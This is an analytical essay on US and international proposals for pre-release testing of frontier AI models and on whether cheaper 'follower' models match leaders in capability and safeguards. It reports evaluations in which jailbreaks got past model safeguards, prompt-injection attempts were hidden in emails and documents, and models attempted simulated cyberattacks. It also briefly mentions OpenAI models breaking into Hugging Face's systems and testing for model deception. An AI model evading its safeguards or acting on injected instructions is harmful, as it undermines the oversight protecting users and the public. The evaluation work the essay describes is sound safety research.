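Also in July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

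Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, laboratories would at first voluntarily share their most advanced models with a U.S.-led body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, signs of deception, and attempts to get around restrictions. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States, regardless of where they were made or whether their weights were public. Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of 2026, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

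The body would count a model as "Frontier-class" if it scored above certain benchmark thresholds, which would be updated regularly as capabilities advanced. If the thresholds rose with the best models, a follower six months behind could fall just below them and escape review, even though it had the same abilities that had triggered the leader's review. A model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after a better one comes out. Amodei's phrase "sufficiently capable" fits a fixed threshold better than a rising one.

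Sexton's version for Third Way is the closest to drug approval. An independent evaluator would have to decide whether each model was safe to release before launch, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government could run the process. Decisions to block a model would have time limits and be reversible where possible. Sexton argues that without such a law, the government would improvise as it did with Fable 5. It later lifted its restrictions on that model without explaining why, or what had changed to make it safe.

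### Bills before Congress

By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills that year, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stronger proposals followed, including a planned SAFE AI Act that three House members described on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). One of the three, Republican Celeste Maloy, said that companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show "they've done their homework" before the systems are widely used.

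A discussion draft followed in early December, the same week Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared both with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation system, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | What a model needs |
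|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | To meet safety standards set by the government, before internal use as well as public release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard |

The first two come closest to full testing. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, several times the usual lag between a leading model and its followers. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

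In Massachusetts, state senators voted in July for a provision under which outside evaluators would have to check the most capable models for catastrophic risks, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House version of the bill lacks this provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

### What would the regulator be approving?

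Carpenter and Ezell of Harvard University examined whether drug-style approval would suit advanced AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the data to decide whether the company may go ahead. This works for medicines partly because everyone can identify the product, usually a molecule.

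The boundaries of an AI model are much less clear. Its developer can change how it behaves by training it a little further. Another company can build it into software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, and a third can add or drop its own monitoring. Any of these changes can alter the risk, so the regulator needs a rule for when a modified model counts as a new product. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required a public report on each new or "substantially modified" model, as summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), but someone still has to decide which modifications are substantial.

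For models from different companies, this problem is worse under an equivalence rule than under full testing, because the regulator must define two products instead of one and then show that evidence about one applies to the other. Carpenter and Ezell raise this last difficulty themselves. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but an incident involving one AI system may be weak evidence about another that differs in its training, tools or safeguards.

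For close variants of a single model, relying on equivalence works better than full testing. A developer might release dozens of slightly modified versions, and fully testing each one would be absurd. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a model might not count as new for regulatory purposes if its properties, such as its architecture and data, are similar or identical to those of an existing model. This would in effect accept equivalence, and any workable system of full testing would need some version of it.

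Carpenter and Ezell, though, see enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as greater obstacles to approval regulation than defining the product. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and can estimate how often a medicine causes it, but nobody can do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Unreliable indicators of risk are more of a problem for full testing, which requires a judgement of absolute risk, than for an equivalence rule, which requires only a comparison of two models' risks. But the equivalence rule still depends on those indicators, because someone must already have used them to judge the reference model acceptable. If that judgement was wrong, a comparison repeats the mistake, whereas a fresh test has some chance of catching it.

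The history of drug regulation also favours starting with full tests. As Carpenter and Ezell recount, the American law of 1906 let the government remove bad medicines only after they were on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they worked in 1962. It added a general shortcut for approving generics in 1984, by which time the FDA had a large stock of evidence to rely on.

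### Too few evaluators and too little money

The main objection to full testing, and the main argument for a shorter review, is that evaluators are scarce and testing delays cheap products. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models reliably and systematically. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Demand for evaluators is also growing. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

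Supporters of testing reply that governments can buy more capacity. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. A single company that meets one of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development, spends ten times that amount. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common industry fund, which would keep them independent and could also spare small developers the cost. ARI accepts that a private market for independent checks does not exist yet and wants the government to do them until one develops.

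Repeated testing is also less wasteful in AI than in medicine, where it means another clinical trial. Evaluators can run existing hacking tasks on a new model without harming anyone. The expensive part is the skilled work of drawing out the model's full ability and attacking its safeguards, and a serious comparison with the model it matches would need much of that work too.

Delay is a stronger objection. Sexton admits that agencies such as the FDA can take years, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. An AI model could be obsolete before such a review ended. A fixed wait of 30 days would be tolerable. If leaders also had to wait 30 days, the rule would not widen the gap between their release dates and a follower's. The follower would lose time only compared with a rule that gave it a faster route.

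But a deadline helps only if the evaluators can meet it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology criticised a June 2026 OpenAI blueprint on this point. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block one, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. Because CAISI has a small staff and new follower models keep arriving, many could reach the market before their tests were finished. If the law instead made developers wait, the queue could keep cheap models off the market. Full testing therefore depends on funding the evaluators first.

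Amodei and Hassabis would reduce the testing burden by exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. That would do little for a successful follower, whose model is by definition nearly as capable as the leader's. Exempting small companies regardless of capability would help followers, but it would abandon the principle that equally dangerous models should face the same tests.

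### Laboratories' commercial interest

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all support outside scrutiny of advanced models before release. All three have money at stake, since compulsory tests would burden their cheaper rivals more.

Amodei denied that protection from competition was ever the aim. His opposition to a ban on Chinese open-weight models supports that denial, as does the exemption for smaller developers in Anthropic's framework. But in the same statement he called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, both of which would slow Chinese developers trying to catch up, however safe their models are.

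The design of the tests affects how much this interest matters. Under Hassabis's plan, leading laboratories would help develop the first tests and their industry would provide most of the funding, which could give them influence over tests their competitors must pass. He wants the body to write its own hidden tests eventually. Sexton warns that auditors paid by the laboratories they check could end up approving models without real scrutiny. ARI would give the government the final say over standards because, it argues, each of the three leading developers has already retreated from its own safety commitments or found a way around them.

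Organisations that don't sell AI models also want compulsory testing. In September 2026, ARI joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards (ARI, 2026). They argued that technology companies cannot be trusted to write the safety rules for their own products.

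## The case for asking less of followers

A third position is that a follower should face a lighter requirement than either a comparison with the leader or a full set of tests. One argument for this is that if people can already get a capability elsewhere, another model that has it adds little danger. Another is that a duty to match the leader's safety makes the leader's product the legal standard, and low-cost rivals may be unable to meet it.

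Most of the critics who make these arguments oppose government approval for any AI model, including the leaders', and have not proposed separate, lighter rules for followers. They would instead accept voluntary testing by a better-funded CAISI, shared testing tools, and quick action against specific threats, which gives some idea of what lighter duties might look like.

### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

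Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought the term into the policy debate in early 2024 with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Many people were then warning that freely downloadable models would help criminals make weapons or run scams. Much of the research behind those warnings tested whether a model could help, but not whether it helped more than a search engine would. A model that explains how to grow a bacterium adds very little risk if a library book explains it just as well.

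Kapoor and colleagues wanted anyone who claimed such a danger to describe the threat, work out how serious it already was without open models, and account for existing defences. The claimant could show how much worse open models made the threat, and whether defenders could adapt, only after taking those steps.

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, comparing the risks of open weights with those of closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the findings changed.

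The 2024 question is still a good one, but it has to be answered again. The agency was judging models that could do little to attack a network without a skilled person in charge, whereas GLM-5.3 has completed multi-stage attacks in tests.

### What developers do when a rival is less careful

Leading developers have written marginal risk into their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may reduce the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area, on three conditions:

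- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to back that up.

The reasoning is that OpenAI's filters can't prevent an attack if the attacker can use the other model, but the filters still get in the way of honest customers. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out. The clause may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger levels in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

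Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise about the second. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it added that this had not happened yet. The July version of the policy was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its website on 2 December.

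If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how that comparison affected the decision, and report what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must all agree. Anthropic must also admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

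Another of its commitments depends on how far behind the followers are. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could, for example, replace its entire research staff, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, which could be soon with followers only months behind. The policy also requires that if all competitors with models that capable can make a strong safety case, Anthropic must match or exceed them, and wait until it can.

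Google DeepMind and Meta adopted related ideas in February 2025. Google DeepMind said in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its use of the protections described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* put a model in the most dangerous class only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which excluded models that could do only what existing tools already did.

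All of these policies govern what a company does about its own models, and they mostly concern leaders reacting to less careful rivals. A lighter rule for followers would apply the same reasoning in reverse, excusing the follower because the leader already offers the capability. Together, they can let each company use the other's model to justify weaker safeguards. A follower releases a model without safeguards, arguing that the leader's model can already do the same things, and the leader then relaxes its own safeguards because the follower's model is available without any. Each can plausibly argue that its own contribution is small, but the public ends up with two poorly protected models instead of one well-protected model. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival slows this process, but the condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards.

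### Moonshot's policy for Kimi K3.1 Pro

At least one follower has adopted its own marginal-risk standard. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). To meet that aim, the company removed computer security data from the model's training text and from the practice tasks it used in later training, but kept general programming.

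Moonshot measured how the precautions affected the model's score on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The released model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thought it unusual for a company to include such an account in a product launch. The model's general programming skills don't seem to have suffered much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

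This is a real precaution, and it is harder to undo than a trained refusal. Someone who downloads the weights can often remove a refusal cheaply, but restoring knowledge the model never had would take suitable data and the computing power to train on it. Still, the trimmed model scored about nine-tenths as high as the untrimmed version, and higher than the previous Kimi.

A bigger problem is the word "absolute". If the frontier includes closed models, as the word suggests, the policy leaves an open-weight developer a lot of room. In the joint British and American tests in July, one set of 41 tasks involved known weaknesses in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. TechInformed reported that the most capable comparison models ran code of their choice in an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. On those figures, Moonshot could have published a model that succeeded in 19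 without breaking its policy. That model would have given everyone a skill that Kimi K3 lacked, and no company could have monitored how they used it.

### Availability with safeguards and without them

The marginal-risk argument depends on what "available" means. Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with both closed models and search engines, which made sense when neither kind of model was very dangerous. The best closed models are now much more dangerous in principle, and their safeguards matter much more.

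Even a poor filter can make a long attack much less likely to succeed. If an attack takes 20 harmful requests in a row, the developer's filter catches one in ten, and the developer bans the account at the first catch, the attacker has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finishing. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. An attacker running an equally capable model on a private machine would face no filter and could not be banned.

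In practice, the gap between a closed model and an open-weight follower is smaller, because attackers can open new accounts, split a task into harmless-looking pieces, or find a jailbreak that defeats the closed model's filter every time. If a reliable jailbreak is circulating and the developer can't fix it, an open-weight follower adds less to what attackers can already do. But the developer of a closed model can usually respond to a jailbreak, while released weights can't be recalled. Anyone who argues that a release adds little therefore needs evidence about what attackers can actually get from the existing model, as well as what it can do.

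The argument is strongest when the existing model is itself open-weight. If people can already download a model that is at least as good at hacking, and its refusals are just as easy to remove, a second such model gives an attacker little new. The European code already uses this comparison to excuse some developers from its rules against theft. Legislators could apply it more widely by letting a follower do less testing for any danger on which it scores no higher than a model that has been downloadable for some time. The first open-weight model at each new level would not qualify, nor would a model that only matched a closed one.

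Such a rule would still have to take price into account. At the prices AISI compared, an attacker with $1,000 could make 80 attempts at a security task with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 3,570 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If one attempt in a thousand works with either model, the attacker is likely to succeed only with the cheaper one. A much cheaper follower therefore adds risk even if it is no more skilful, and people want followers mainly because they are cheap.

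### How small increases add up

Even honest comparisons can allow a large rise in risk if each new release joins the baseline for the next. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year is 1%, and that a regulator allows any release that raises the chance by no more than a tenth of its current level. If ten followers each add as much as the rule allows, the chance rises to about 2.6%.

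| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Rise since the last release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00% | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 1.10% | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 5th | 1.46% | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 2.36% | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

After ten releases the risk is 1% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6%, even though nobody has broken the rule. Later releases are also allowed to add more risk, because the regulator measures them against a more dangerous world. The first could add 0.10 percentage points and the tenth 0.24.

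Any number of perfect copies would add no risk, but each follower is likely to differ a little from the last. It may be slightly better at biology, run on a smaller computer, or have safeguards that are easier to remove. At the 2026 pace of releases, ten such models could appear quickly, and their small differences could add up.

The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use in places. OpenAI's test for dangerous biological help measures how much a model adds for a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For one of its biological thresholds, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under either approach, a company can't argue that a capability is harmless because another company released it last month. However, OpenAI does take into account the risk from other companies' current models when it decides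 how much protection a dangerous model needs, so its baseline for safeguards still moves.

A fixed baseline takes away most of what the marginal-risk argument offers followers. The tenth follower in the example, if measured against 2021, is held responsible for the whole 159%, although it caused only a small part of that and keeping it off the market would not undo the rest. A regulator could instead limit total risk and let followers use up what remains, but then approval would depend on the order of release. It could also move the baseline forward only by a deliberate decision, after finding that a capability had spread so widely that one more model with it would make no practical difference. This would at least make someone responsible for noticing how much the total risk had grown.

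### Whether the rule would protect the leaders

The competition argument would apply even if a comparison measured risk perfectly. Under an equivalence duty, the leader's decisions about its own product become requirements for everyone else. If the leader employs a large team to watch for misuse around the clock, a follower has to do that too, or show that something cheaper works as well. Monitoring that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a hypothetical leader's $20 billion revenue, but 20% of a hypothetical follower's $100 million. The leader might even add expensive safeguards partly because its rivals would have to copy them.

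A duty to match another model's safety can also penalise a better design. A follower might remove dangerous knowledge during training, much as Moonshot tried to do, and need fewer filters as a result. If evaluators compared safeguards one by one, the follower's model would look worse than the leader's. To avoid this, they would have to compare the two models' overall risk, which is much harder.

Published criticism of AI approval is more general. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, a 2023 essay by Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, made an early case against a licensing agency. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the case again, after Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested in 2026 that advanced models should be "proven safe" like drugs. It argues that large companies can hire lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups, university laboratories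 and open-source developers cannot. It also says that officials are blamed when they approve a harmful product, but almost never when people suffer because a good one was delayed. Its main example is the heart drug propranolol, which became available in Europe three years before the FDA approved it in 1968. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978.

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro rejects the comparison between AI models and drugs. He argues that models are information products, closer to software or publishing, and that American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of licensing it beforehand. He expects companies under an approval system to compete on their standing with regulators more than on the quality of their models. He also compares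 AI with encryption, arguing that restricting the main American suppliers would do little to stop determined criminals, who could get similar capabilities from abroad.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute predicts that any agency with the power to approve models will come under the influence of the companies it regulates and will punish those out of political favour. But he thinks the government's improvised restrictions on Fable 5 were worse than a formal process, because the government gave no public reasons and offered no appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get the restrictions lifted. Londoño wants Congress to pass clear rules that apply only to significant risks. Followers may gain more from such rules than leaders, since a small company is less likely to get a meeting at the White House.

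These objections are stronger against full testing than against a shorter review. The propranolol delays involved a new drug that needed a full application, which the 1984 law doesn't require for generics. Castro's point about speech would apply to any compulsory check before release, even a short one, and American courts would have to decide how far it extends.

Proving safety would also burden some developers more than others. For a company that trains a model with nearly three trillion parameters, as Moonshot did, a few months of evaluators' time would be a minor cost. The burden would be much heavier for a university group or start-up that downloads such a model and adapts it. If the law counted every adapted version as a new product, these smaller groups would suffer, as critics say. A rule that covered only the original developer and anyone who materially increased the danger would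 avoid most of this problem.

The risk of protecting leaders also depends on whether followers have a choice. If matching the leader is the only way onto the market, a leader can shut rivals out by making its own product hard to match. It can't do this if rivals can always choose a full assessment instead of showing equivalence, as they can under both the scheme set out earlier and the European code. That option helps little, though, if no evaluators are available to do the assessment.

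### The open letter and Amodei's answer

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their price. In response, technology companies published the open letter that Amodei disputed, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed after first staying out, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

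The signatories say that open weights let start-ups, hospitals and schools use advanced AI without paying the leaders' prices for every task. They also expect competition to spread from models to chips, cloud services and applications. They want governments to avoid "premature restrictions", pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. Many of them would profit, since Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run downloaded models, and Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers to run them on. They have a clear interest in light rules, just as Anthropic has in compulsory tests.

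The signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a large community can find weaknesses in an open model that outsiders would never see in a closed one. If everyone depends on a few closed models, a single failure or break-in could affect everyone. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", with no assumption that closed models are safer.

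Amodei's statement, which Anthropic published a few days later, agreed with much of this. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and accepted that they strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he did not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, though the letter says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. He feared that biology favours attackers, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried out Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow defence is even in the best case. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which might make open weights safer.

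Supporters of open weights have a good reply on computer security. Attackers and defenders both look for flaws, but once a defender has found one and the software's maker has fixed it, everyone who installs the fix is protected. Moonshot made a similar point in October, saying that open models help organisations inspect older systems that get little attention. Closed models are also less dependable for this work. Companies that used Fable 5 to find their own weaknesses lost it in June when the government stepped in, and Londoño notes that it came back with tighter limits and switched to weaker models more often. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from a hospital's security team, so for that team the permanence that worries Amodei is a reason to choose open weights.

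But fixes take time to write and install, so it matters who gets the capability first. OpenAI signed the letter, yet its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders have an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants them to find and fix flaws before the ability to attack becomes widely available. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking skill four to seven months after closed ones, defenders have roughly that long. A lighter rule that let followers release sooner would shorten the window, and a review that delayed them by a month would lengthen it.

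The reply is weaker in biology, because nobody can quickly distribute a fix for the human immune system. The letter gives no biological example. Its supporters could argue that a model's advice adds little marginal risk, because an attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. That may be true of a particular model, and an evaluator can test it by measuring how much the model helps untrained people. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation but disagree with Amodei about whether it must happen before release. For a disease that could spread worldwide, the harm would be demonstrated only after an outbreak had begun.

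## Whether safety is copied along with capability

Equal test scores show that two AI models can solve similar problems, not that they are equally safe. Each developer trains its own weights, usually on different data and by a different method. A generic drug is as safe as its reference because both contain the same molecule, but two AI models with equal scores are more like unrelated drugs that lower blood pressure by the same amount, and the side effects of each have to be studied separately.

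Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that capability spreads much more easily than safeguards. The two models could still be equally safe if both companies took similar precautions, or if the follower was trained on the leader's answers and picked up some of its cautious behavior.

### Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2

An independent safety evaluation found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had dual-use capabilities (skills useful to both researchers and attackers) similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but refused requests far less often. A regulator who checked only for similar capability would have passed it.

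CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) separates capability from safeguards more carefully than most evaluations do. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off when measuring capability, then tested safeguards on the versions the public can buy, with the developers' filters on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with nothing added, as a private user would.

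Even on capability, whether GLM-5.2 matched the leaders depends on which tests one picks. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
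| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on known flaws in Chrome | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on science and mathematics, but little more than half as well at building attacks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the first independent check contradicted that claim. The model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote itself and that no developer could have trained on.

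The results on safeguards were mixed. CAISI put 30 requests to GLM-5.2 that openly stated a malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading a network's defences. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. When a jailbreak did change the answer, the new answer tended to be less detailed. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that required it to build a working attack step by step, over as many as 300 messages, and it never refused. Those tasks contained no statement that the user meant harm, and a competent criminal would also avoid saying so.

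GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. It answered them much more often than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how readily the model answers but not how useful its answers would be.

The French non-profit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses most malicious requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI, like CAISI in its ten attack-building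 tasks, gave the model tasks without stating a criminal motive.

Refusals are an imperfect measure of safety, though. A model that refuses every cyber task can't help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and a stricter model might have declined. Closed models also have weaknesses that can't be found by counting refusals. The Next Web reports that when the non-profit Far.ai tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, it turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many kinds of request. Followers should be compared with the leaders' real safeguards, but these are uneven, and a follower might match the weakest of them and still be unsafe.

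### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the models it followed, as well as poorly protected. In the joint British and American tests, it failed to run code of its choice in any of the 41 Chrome tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. It scored 32% with credit for partial progress, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the leading American models at 76%.

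The simulated break-in looks more worrying when one considers completed attacks as well as the averages of 17 and 28.5 steps out of 32. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven. If one in ten is the true rate, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The simulation was easier than a real attack would be, because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route in.

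Kimi K3 scored below the leaders, so it would meet the European code's condition on benchmark scores. It would probably fail the condition on known differences, because anyone who had read the evaluation would know that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so the evaluation can't show how much weaker Kimi K3's safeguards were than those of the American models.

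### Followers that refuse often

Some followers have done better on safety tests than some leaders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected scores from two sets of tests run at Stanford University in late 2025. One set measures how often a model refuses requests that companies' policies or government rules treat as harmful. In the institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 came next with 0.79, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (0.71). Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.55 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.48. Grok-4, a closed American model, scored lowest at 0.40.

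On these figures, the company that made a model matters more than the model's country of origin or whether it came first. A rule that presumed every follower to be unsafe would have been too strict on Qwen3 and too lenient on Grok-4. But these models are more than a year old, and the test consists of written requests, which GLM-5.2 also handled fairly well.

The second set shows how an average can mislead. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), R1's overall score of 0.87 was not far below GPT-5's 0.98. But that average includes tests of social bias and of simple dangerous questions, on which nearly every model does well. On HarmBench, a harder collection of harmful requests, R1 scored 0.47 and GPT-5 scored 0.98.

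Newer evidence suggests that followers can take precautions. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model read while working for a user. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks designed for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's testers still got past that model's safeguards with simple techniques, so a developer that tries to match a leader's safety may not have succeeded.

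Follower models can also have traits that no leading model has. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, its answers to political questions agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, and 7% when it was asked in English. An evaluator who tested only in English and only for the reference model's known faults would have missed most of this agreement.

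### What distillation passes on

Distillation seems the most promising way to copy safety, because the student learns to reproduce whatever the teacher wrote and should learn to refuse if the teacher's answers include refusals. But a follower that wants a model that is better at programming sends the teacher programming problems, which the teacher has little reason to refuse. If the teacher does refuse one, the follower will probably discard the answer because it doesn't solve the problem. A closed service's other safeguards, such as filters, identity checks and bans, work outside the model, so a student can't learn them from the model's answers.

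Distillation can even weaken refusals that a student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers distilled only harmless tasks into students that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Across different model families, the students got better at the tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The choice of template, the standard wording placed around each question during training, made the damage worse. All the experiments used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers expect the same problem when a developer retrains all the weights, though perhaps to a different degree.

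*DART* (2026) reports a similar loss from a project that taught a model to judge when people from different demographic groups should be treated differently. The student learned the teacher's reasoning, but not the restraint that had kept the teacher's answers safe. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge of a task but lose constraints that the teacher follows without stating them. After they audited and repaired the student, the final model was more accurate than the one they had started with (69% against 39%) and less toxic, so a developer that checks for the loss can do something about it.

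A developer can also distil refusals on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher model to refuse nearly everything, then trained students on a selective version of its behaviour. The students took on the teacher's safety features without refusing too many of 805 harmless test requests. The method worked on all four base models tested. Weak refusals in a follower are therefore more likely to come from its developer's priorities than from a technical barrier.

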